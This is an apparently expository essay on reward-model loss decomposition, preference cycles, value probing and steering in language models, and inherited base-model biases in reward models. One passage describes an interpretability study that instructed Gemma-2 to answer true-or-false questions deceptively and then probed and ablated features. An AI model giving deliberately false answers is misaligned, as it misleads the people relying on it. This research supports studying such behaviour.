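When a reward model predicts pooled choices badly, its features may be too coarse or the choices may not fit any reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found an exact way to divide the loss between these two problems. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability, across annotators, of choosing one reply over another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that look the same to the model's features, and let $q$ be the probability that the reward model predicts. Then

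$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The excess loss is the model's average penalty minus the penalty of a model that predicts every $\bar p$ exactly. It has two parts. Embedding loss comes from differences between pairs that the features don't capture, and agreement cost comes from the difference between what can be predicted from the features and what the reward predicts. The two parts add up exactly to the excess loss because a reward computed from the features must give the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only the average $\bar p$ over those pairs affects how well it fits.

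Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with a cycle of three replies, each preferred to the next with probability 2/3. Dana, Eli and Farah produce this cycle, and two yes-or-no features describe their replies:

| Reply | Reveals that Alex is unwell | Withholds the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Deflect | No | Yes |
| Hint | Yes | Yes |
| Tell | Yes | No |

Suppose the model has only the feature for whether the reply reveals that Alex is unwell. Hinting and telling then look identical. People choose deflecting over hinting with probability 2/3 and over telling with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/2. The model predicts 1/2 for every pair and loses

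$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} = 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

per comparison. All of it is embedding loss, because 1/2 is the correct average for pairs that look the same.

With both features, the model can distinguish all three replies, and the embedding loss disappears. But the best reward still gives them equal scores, because raising any one score improves one prediction and worsens another by the same amount. The model again predicts 1/2 and loses 0.057 nats, all of it agreement cost.

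An investigator who tests each change separately could easily misdiagnose this failure. Adding the second feature leaves the loss unchanged, so the feature looks irrelevant. Keeping one feature and replacing the reward with a model that predicts each pair directly also leaves the loss unchanged, so the form of the objective looks adequate. Making both changes removes the loss, because the failure combines a missing feature with a limit on what the objective's form can represent. This is another reason to leave each change in place for later tests.

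### Why richer features can raise the agreement cost

Adding a feature while keeping the old ones cannot raise embedding loss, because the model then averages over smaller groups of pairs, but it can raise agreement cost, because replies that used to look the same become separate options whose comparisons may form a cycle.

Adding a feature cannot make the total worse for the best possible reward, although Dong and colleagues call it a tradeoff. A reward can always ignore the new feature, so any rise in agreement cost is at most as large as the fall in embedding loss. In Alex's case the two are equal.

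Better features sometimes reduce both the embedding loss and the agreement cost. Suppose one person chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They give one kind of reply a reward of 0 and a second kind a reward of 2. Of a third kind, they give half the replies 0 and the other half 4. If the features cannot separate the good and bad replies of the third kind, that kind appears to tie with the second and beat the first 74% of the time, while the second beats the first 88% of the time. No reward function fits these averages, even though one fits this person's preferences perfectly. Adding the missing feature removes both the embedding loss and the agreement cost, so a high agreement cost measured with poor features does not prove a form limit.

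For the general case, Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2\,\bar P$$

Here $e$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. $\bar P$ is a weighted probability that three random replies form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin, and $\ell$ is the log-odds of a majority with exactly that margin. They also proved that as features become richer, $e$ never rises and a lower bound on $\bar P$ never falls, though they acknowledge that $\bar P$ itself may fall.

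The lower bound on the loss can change even when the loss stays the same. Dong and colleagues' formulas include random draws that pair a reply with itself, which lowers the loss in Alex's case from 0.057 to 0.038. The bound is 0.037 with one feature and 0.012 with both, although the true loss is 0.038 in both cases.

The split assumes only that the reward is computed from the features, but the other results need more assumptions. The claims about richer features assume that these features still distinguish any replies that the poorer features did. That holds if a developer adds features to a fixed list, but fine-tuning a whole network can change the old features too. The lower bound also assumes that the reward's prediction for each pair is no more extreme than $\tilde p$. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but an ordinary fit can violate it. In the example with replies A, B and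 C, the best-fitting reward predicts that 74% of people prefer A to C, when only 60% do.

The experiments used synthetic annotators, joke ratings from the Jester dataset, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The synthetic annotators came in several types whose differences created cycles, and their features were random binary codes of increasing length. For the real data, the features came from pretrained sentence encoders. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

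Richer features cannot worsen the best possible fit, so something else must explain the intermediate minimum. Training may have stopped before it found the best scores. The researchers also tested DPO by keeping a policy fixed and averaging its implied rewards within groups of replies that looked the same. Averaging can improve a bad set of scores, and this alone might make coarse features look better. The experiments therefore support the claim that loss moves from one term to the other more strongly than they support using fewer features.

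Developers usually train the features and the reward together, but Dong and colleagues found no reason to expect this to find the best balance. The total loss rose in a ten-round simulation that kept shifting the data towards highly rewarded replies.

### How to estimate the two terms

The split suggests a practical test with three models trained on the same comparisons. One is the reward model. Another takes the same features for both replies and predicts the choice directly, without giving each reply a score, so it can represent a cycle. The last also predicts choices directly, but reads the full prompt and replies. In Alex's case, their average penalties on new comparisons would be:

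| Model | One feature | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Reward computed from the features | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Direct prediction from the features | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| Direct prediction from the full text | 0.637 | 0.637 |

The difference between the bottom two rows estimates the embedding loss, and the difference between the top two estimates the agreement cost. Both estimates need only one label per comparison. If the models are well trained, about 130 new comparisons would distinguish 0.693 from 0.637. Detecting a loss as small as the one in the Chatbot Arena votes would take around 9,000.

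But the estimates are only as good as the models. A poorly trained full-text model will make the embedding loss look too small, and a poorly trained reward model or an overly simple scoring layer will make the agreement cost look too large. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a seven-billion-parameter Llama model describes each prompt and reply with 4,096 numbers. With so many features, two different replies will almost never look identical to the scoring layer, so the embedding loss should be close to zero. But a scoring layer that only adds up weighted features may be unable to use the differences, so the investigator should try a more flexible one before attributing the agreement cost to a cycle.

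Checking the full-text model directly requires many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets allow. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgements per pair, and one of its datasets had three to five. That is too few to measure a loss of this size. If three people judge a pair on which the population is evenly split, chance alone produces an apparent loss of 0.22 nats on average, nearly four times the loss in Alex's case. Measuring a two-thirds majority with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 90 judgements of a pair, so it is better to have many people judge a few well-chosen sets of three replies.

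The same people should judge all three pairs in a set, because their answers can show whether a cycle comes from consistent people who disagree or from individuals who contradict themselves. Dana, Eli and Farah would never contradict themselves, but if everyone instead made each choice independently with the same two-to-one odds, a third of them would give answers that form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying the types of annotator behind the data requires rankings of three or more replies, because comparisons of two are not enough. Using a language model as the only annotator doesn't rule out cycles either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that one model's repeated choices can mix several competing rankings and form a cycle. If the cycle comes from groups of consistent people, a separate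 reward for each group may fit their preferences where a shared reward cannot.

### Agreement that a forced choice hides

A reward model can have no excess loss and still fail to capture what people think. If annotators split evenly between two replies, equal rewards fit their choices perfectly. But the annotators could have split because everyone found both replies acceptable, because everyone disliked both, or because each reply offended half of them, and equal rewards don't distinguish these cases.

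Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *Hidden Consensus* by asking people to judge each reply separately. Three people from a pool of twenty Malaysians judged the three replies to each of 107 prompts, and each person could accept any number of replies. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three judges accepted a reply with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted a reply that explained the tension between national identity and business norms. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the second reply.

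For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three replies had majority support. Chua and colleagues treat this as evidence that several answers can be valid from different cultural or practical points of view. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies they judged. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more replies were no less likely to agree with the majority, but the 79% could still reflect the high overall acceptance rate.

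Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that at least some people accepted an answer for its content. Even then, a lasting disagreement may not reflect several valid views, and Saravanan and colleagues say they do not assume that it does.

The comparison with a single winner also has limits. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, which would score every reply instead of keeping only one. Two replies with similar support could get similar scores, and the less popular one might disappear only when a developer trains a policy to maximise the reward. In 44 of the 107 prompts, replies tied for first place, so the winner depended partly on how the researchers broke ties.

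Separate judgements are still a useful addition to forced choices. In Alex's case, an investigator could ask annotators whether each reply is acceptable and why, and include a few replies that nobody should accept. If annotators reject those replies but accept both the deflection and the hint, an even split between the two probably doesn't mean they are indifferent to privacy.

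## Looking for the value inside a language model

If a language model still leaks Alex's diagnosis even though its data contain the value and a single reward can express it, an investigator can examine the network itself. At each layer, the network represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. Researchers generally assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that texts involving the concept lie further along it. An investigator can look for a direction that separates betrayals from permitted disclosures, change the activations along it, and count the leaks again. Many mistakes come from the search for this direction, because texts about privacy differ from other texts in many ways unrelated to privacy.

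### Writing texts that differ only in the value

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, ran into this problem when they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. They listed the 25 most frequent content words in each set, and 22 of the words on each list were missing from the other. The security texts often mentioned "online", "digital" and "financial", so a probe trained on them might have learned to detect those topics instead of the value. Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn each positive text into a negative one by reversing the character's choice and keeping the scenario, pronouns and sentence structure. This reduced the unmatched words to 8 on each list, including "safe" and "freely", which relate to security or its opposite. A hundred such pairs were enough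 for their method.

A probe could still succeed by detecting the word "safe". In Alex's case, we can remove even that clue by writing texts in sets of four:

| What Alex said | Whom the friend told | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague may know, the doctor may not | The colleague | Permitted |
| The doctor may know, the colleague may not | The colleague | Betrayal |
| The doctor may know, the colleague may not | The doctor | Permitted |
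| The colleague may know, the doctor may not | The doctor | Betrayal |

The top two texts contain the same words but have opposite verdicts, and so do the bottom two. A method that only counts words therefore can't do better than 50% accuracy. Half of the texts should put the refusal first, because otherwise the probe could just check whether the friend told the person Alex named first. These sets test only whether the model keeps track of consent. The investigator also needs pairs in which nobody has stated a rule, like the doctor who discusses a patient with a specialist or with dinner guests.

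### Training the probe and ruling out easier explanations

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{betrayal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The weights define the probe's direction. With 2,048 activations and 64 training texts, such a probe can nearly always sort the training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Only its accuracy on other texts is evidence that it has found a real pattern.

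To explain why a model leaked private information in a conversation about lunch, the probe should read the activations just before the model begins its reply in that conversation, not at the end of a question about privacy.

Researchers should test a probe on different kinds of text from those it was trained on. A probe trained on medical secrets and salaries, for instance, should also work on pregnancies. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested a probe meant to tell whether a moral question was about rules or about consequences, each time training it on three sources of text and testing it on the fourth. The probe was at least 90% accurate on three of the four sources but failed on the one where both kinds of question opened with nearly the same words.

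The study then tried classifiers that only count words and short phrases. They scored 100% on texts like the training texts, so a high score on such texts is not evidence about the model. On new questions, the classifiers fell to 50% and 44% and the probe fell to 59%, while a list of keywords scored 75%. *Rule vs. Consequence* concludes that the probe picks up something beyond word statistics, but this seems generous. All four scores on the new questions are multiples of 1/32, so there may have been only 32 questions, and the probe could easily have got 19 of them right by luck.

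A probe can also score high because most of the examples have the same label. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, a probe on one of Google's Gemma models reached 96.7% accuracy on one pair of values. But always guessing the more common label would have scored 90.0%, because the model usually chose the same side. A probe on another model scored 93.3% against a baseline of 53.3%, which is much better evidence.

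Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which tests how much the probe can learn on its own. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. For that task, probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect, while those trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the other check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in a vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on this control task. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards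 memorisation and is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. This objection is fair for grammar but matters less for privacy, where the investigator worries that the probe has memorised which recipients are usually acceptable. Giving each recipient, such as the pharmacist or the landlord, a random label would show how easily the probe can memorise them.

### Six moral foundations in one family of models

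*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied several of these checks to values. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which traces people's moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The study examined three OLMo models, which the research institute Ai2 has released openly, including copies saved during training. For each concern, it paired 40 moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic, then trained a probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8.

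In the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, every probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at at least one of the 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson points out that a probe with a perfect score on 16 sentences could have a true accuracy as low as 79%. Copies of the model saved during training provide better evidence. The probes averaged 51% before any training, 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000, so they depend on something the model learned. However, accuracy in the finished model was already at least 94% at the first layer, where the network has hardly begun to combine words, so much of what the probes detect may be the meanings of individual words.

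The main question was how the six directions relate to one another. They would all point the same way if the model represented only that a text was about morality, and would be at right angles if it represented the concerns as unrelated. The study measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, was only 0.013, although probes could detect them just as easily. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common.

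It is less clear what the moral probes have in common. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own matched twin, the average cosine similarity between those concepts rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral ones. The choice of neutral sentences can evidently create a common component. The moral probes avoid this problem because they use matched twins, but moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and the study did not control for that.

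Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The study found no sign of this grouping, but its test could not have produced a statistically significant result. There are only ten ways to split six directions into two groups of three, so even if the predicted split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. The predicted split never ranked above fourth, which is only weak evidence against the prediction.

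Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of concerns. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. These probes averaged 94.2% accuracy, but each was tested on only four pairs of texts, and the average counts only each probe's best layer. If the 16 layers were independent, random guessing on eight texts would average about 80% at the best layer. The layers are far from independent, so the accuracy expected from guessing is lower, but still well above 50%.

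About 12% of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane of the two concerns it involved, compared with 4% for concerns it did not involve. The study interprets the remainder of the direction as evidence that the model represents moral tension itself. The remainder could also reflect style, as the study mentions, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements. The probes also compared dilemmas with neutral texts, so they do not measure which side the model would take.

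The original six probes had an accuracy of only 61% on the dilemmas in the main model and 54% in a larger one. Yet their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral twin in over 95% of pairs. The directions had carried over to the new kind of text, but the cut-off between "moral" and "neutral" no longer fit. An investigator who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the model didn't represent these concerns in stories.

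### Information that the model does not use

A direction that separates the texts may have no effect on what the model does. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), checked this with the kind of erasure that Harding's test for use requires. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, removing it changes the activations to

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

and leaves every other direction as it was. They removed grammatical properties such as part of speech just before the layer that predicts words, then checked whether the predictions got worse. Their main conclusion was that a high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property for its task.

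*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, says the test assumes that a probe can find the property and that the removal takes out only that property. A network may also hold the same information in several directions, so removing a single direction "is not a necessity test", as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns. The investigator should train a new probe after each removal and repeat the process until new probes do no better than guessing. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage comes from removing directions at all.

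Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined what a successful probe reads. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each one would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, compared with about 2 of the top 200 expected by chance.

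They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many of the model's answers flipped:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive in the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
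| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model kept giving well-formed answers throughout. Removing the features most aligned with the probe disturbed the probe about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but it flipped half as many answers.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what the probe reads, although the paper's title suggests that it doesn't. The paper's narrower finding is that alignment with the probe is a bad way to pick out the features that matter. Removing the direction also didn't make the model honest. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", and in one run the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The results come from one layer of one model on one task, but they are still a good reason to test a privacy direction by counting leaks, since a large change in the probe's reading may not change the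 replies.

Probes can also miss information that affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, then used a method called activation patching. They ran the model on two images, copied the activations at one position from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. The first image had two shapes, and the second had only one of them. In the middle layers, copying the activations of the shared shape changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could read the total count only poorly from such positions. In the last layers, probes read the count from these positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect.

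Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the model has already collected the count elsewhere, and the copies remaining at the shapes have no effect. They call this explanation preliminary, and the images are far simpler than a conversation about Alex. But a language model also moves information from one token to another, so a probe on the word "colleague" in an early layer and a probe at the end of the prompt might give opposite results about whether the model represents that the colleague shouldn't be told.

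### Steering the model and measuring what it does

Steering usually means adding a direction to the activations instead of removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Adding and removing a direction test different things. If the model leaks more after the investigator removes the privacy direction, it had been relying on that direction. If adding more of the direction makes the model leak less, the later layers can respond to a push in that direction, though they may never receive one in normal use.

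The largest steering study of moral values is Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. It covers seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a version of each trained to follow instructions. For each of five moral foundations, Yu and colleagues took the average activations for texts about breaches of the foundation and subtracted the average for other texts, such as those about breaches of social convention. They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, so the directions must come from pretraining. Some were faint, though, and the study shows only that scores reached at least 0.55 at the best layer, where guessing would score 0.5.

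When Yu and colleagues steered the models, answers to a moral questionnaire changed steadily with the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. After instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B became about three and a half times as responsive to steering, while the Qwen models became two to four times less responsive. Mistral-7B became twenty times as responsive, but that may partly reflect how badly its base version answers questionnaires. The study measures behaviour only by questionnaire ratings, which predict choices in realistic situations rather weakly.

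Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best matched each direction. In 17 of 20 cases, this changed the answers more than steering with the full direction did. Tiwari and colleagues chose features in much the same way but found that they had little effect. The studies used different tasks and models, and Yu and colleagues added features while Tiwari and colleagues removed them. Both results could be right, because a model may respond strongly to an added feature that it hardly uses otherwise.

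Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested whether a value has the same direction in abstract and concrete texts. They trained probes for ten values, including equality and curiosity, on short discussions of what each value means. The probes also responded to the right value in stories about particular events, such as children deciphering a diary found in an attic, and in written reasoning about decisions. All six models tested showed this pattern. This is a demanding held-out test because a story about curiosity need not contain the word.

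Steering a model along the equality direction changed whether it judged a concrete event to involve equality and which of two actions it chose, but hardly changed its judgements of abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" that resist interference.

I doubt that the result needs so interesting an explanation.

The models were already nearly certain about most of the abstract statements, whereas Zhang and colleagues had excluded concrete events that a model was too certain about. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of every judgement. A judgement at 50% rises to 73%, but one at 99% rises only to 99.6%, and one at 1% to 2.7%. If half of the abstract statements start at 99% and half at 1%, their average moves from 50% to 51%, a change too small to notice on a graph. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such polarised judgements are hard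 to steer. A fairer comparison would use abstract statements that the model is unsure about.

### What a steering direction may contain besides the value

A quick way to get a direction for privacy is to tell a model that it values privacy and record how its activations change. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, show how this can go wrong. They collected replies to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of the ten Schwartz values. Within each set, they subtracted the average activations of replies that did not express the value from those of replies that did. They called the result the "intrinsic" direction for replies without the instruction and the "prompted" direction for replies with it.

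Both directions worked for steering. Han and colleagues then removed from each one whatever it shared with the other. The table shows the average effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across five languages:

| Direction added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
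| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire after the part it shared with the intrinsic direction was removed. Part of the remainder had little to do with any particular value. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values, and adding it also made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as marking gender correctly in a translation. A privacy direction built from prompts may therefore partly reflect obedience to the prompt. The advantage of the prompted remainder almost disappeared in free-form answers, so it may depend on the questionnaire format.

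Alex's case is a conflict between values. Che and Wu (2026) studied such conflicts in *Constitutional Value Potentials* by writing requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants to publish the details of a friend's breakup in a newsletter and says the friend agreed. The researchers sampled replies from five models and had another AI model score how well each reply preserved each value.

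Their method looks for one direction $u$ that all the conflicts share and gives each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$. It predicts which value will win from

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(u\cdot h),$$

much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from differences in reward. This allows an unusually strict test. If other conflicts have fixed the numbers for honesty and autonomy, the formula makes a prediction for honesty against autonomy without a single labelled example of that conflict. For conflicts held out in this way, the average score was between 0.69 and 0.81 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

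A second experiment used some labels from the conflict it was predicting and compared the activations with word counts. When an instruction said which value should win, the activations just before the reply scored 0.79 to 0.88 and word counts scored 0.68 to 0.70. A predictor given only the value the instruction favoured also scored about 0.7, so the words of the request added almost nothing. Che and Wu then applied the same predictors to plain requests without the instruction, where the activations scored 0.73 to 0.79 and word counts 0.47 to 0.54. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can work when nothing in the prompt names the value, as in the lunch example.

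In steering tests on Qwen2.5-7B, switching from a strong push towards one value to an equally strong push towards the other changed the balance between them by 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The steering directions again came only from conflicts other than the one being tested. Directions fitted to the tested conflict changed the balance by 59.0 points, and random directions changed it by 3.2 points on average, although some random directions had large effects.

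However, almost any of the directions would have worked. When Che and Wu steered one conflict with the direction for another, the balance moved more than 10 points the intended way in 86% of 90 comparisons. The directions seem to share something like "do what the user asks" against "be careful". If adding a privacy direction stops the leak of Alex's diagnosis, it may have made the model more cautious about everything. The investigator should therefore repeat the test with directions for honesty and harmlessness, and with the matched conversations in which sharing is fine.

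### What each pattern of results supports

To study the leak of Alex's diagnosis, the investigator needs some conversations in which the model leaks it and some in which the model keeps it secret. Adding the direction is informative when the model leaks the diagnosis, and removing the direction is informative when the model keeps the secret.

| Probe, after all the controls | Removing the direction where the model keeps secrets | Adding it where the model leaks | Most likely reading |
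|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the value | More leaks | Fewer leaks | The model uses the value but gives it too little weight, or misjudges some cases |
| Finds the value | No change | Fewer leaks | Unused representation |
| Finds the value | No change | No change | The probe reads a by-product, or something that merely accompanies the value |
| Finds nothing | Not possible | Not possible | Missing feature, data gap, or a probe that missed the value |

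In the first row, the information is both decodable and causal. To decide between the two readings, the investigator can check the probe's output for the conversations that went wrong. If the output is "permitted" when the friend tells the colleague, the model has probably misjudged the case. If the output is "betrayal" and the model leaks anyway, something else, most likely helpfulness, outweighed the value.

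The second row is the clearest sign that a model lacks a value it could have had. The same pattern might appear in models that explain what is wrong with an unjust rule but still refuse to help anyone get around it. However, "no change" is evidence of this only if the removal worked. If a new probe can still find the value afterwards, the removal was incomplete and the model has not yet been properly tested. The result also applies only to the task tested.

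A probe that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because it may have read the wrong layer or token, or the value may depend on a combination of activations that a linear probe can't read. The method for finding the direction also matters. Reblitz-Richardson also tried a common shortcut, taking the main direction of variation between the paired sentences, and it classified them badly even though ordinary probes on the same pairs were nearly perfect. A small test can also fail to detect a working probe. An investigator needs about 200 test texts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probe with 60% accuracy from guessing.

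Before reporting that the value is absent, the investigator should use the same number of pairs to train a probe for something the model certainly represents, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If that probe also fails, the method is at fault. Patching is a check that needs no probe. Suppose the model keeps the secret only when the prompt mentions confidentiality. Copying activations from a conversation with that prompt into one without it, one layer and position at a time, may show where the difference that stops the leak is located, even if no probe can read it. The investigator can also train the model further on a few examples. If it then protects other kinds of secret too, the probe probably missed something.

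## A worked diagnosis of reward models built on different base models

Reward models built on Meta's Llama language models rank human values differently from those built on Google's Gemma, even when developers train both on the same human comparisons. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues traced this difference to biases that reward models keep from their base models, then tried to remove it through training. Unlike Alex's leak, this failure is documented, and their experiments cover enough of the tests to narrow down its cause.

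### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. They then sorted the tokens by score, so they didn't have to guess in advance which answers would be revealing.

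One developer had built a reward model on each family using the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom". The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" almost as high, at 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 0.11 predicts that people would pick "freedom" over "LOVE" only 53% of the time. The gap is larger in the Gemma-based model. "Freedom" is not among its top twenty or so tokens, so it scored below 3.86, which predicts that people would pick "LOVE" over "freedom" more than 67% of the time.

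The 2025 study could not settle whether the base model was responsible. A model's position on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, was a far better predictor than its base model of which other models ranked tokens similarly. The top three models were all built on Gemma, so it was hard to separate base model from leaderboard position as explanations.

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst, with small wording changes such as "in the world" instead of "ever". They also replaced their own reading of the rankings with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which means forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Scoring each word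 takes a separate run of the model, so for the 54 prompts they scored only words on the lists.

When the question asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. If both sets of ranks follow bell curves with the same spread, a random rank from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

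On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models, since their top ten also contained more communion words than agency words.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models then ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This reversal matters because reward models can favour a word for reasons unrelated to value. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they studied gave common words higher scores. A model that favoured "freedom" for such a reason would score it highly for both questions. The 2026 study also found differences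 in words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, but these pointed the same way for the greatest and the worst thing, so they may reflect the words rather than the models' values.

The comparison between base models is confounded by size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama-based ones have between 3 and 8 billion. Testing 54 closely paraphrased prompts shows that the result does not depend on one wording, but it does not make up for the small number of models.

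### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built on should show it too. Christian and colleagues took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both families and recorded how likely each language model was to give them as answers. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma 2 2B did when asked for the greatest thing, and the order again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this pattern, so the difference existed before any training on human preferences.

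They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. If $\beta$ is the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

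The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives DPO from this formula. Christian and colleagues applied the formula to Gemma and Llama as if Llama had been trained from Gemma, although it was not. The formula then gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

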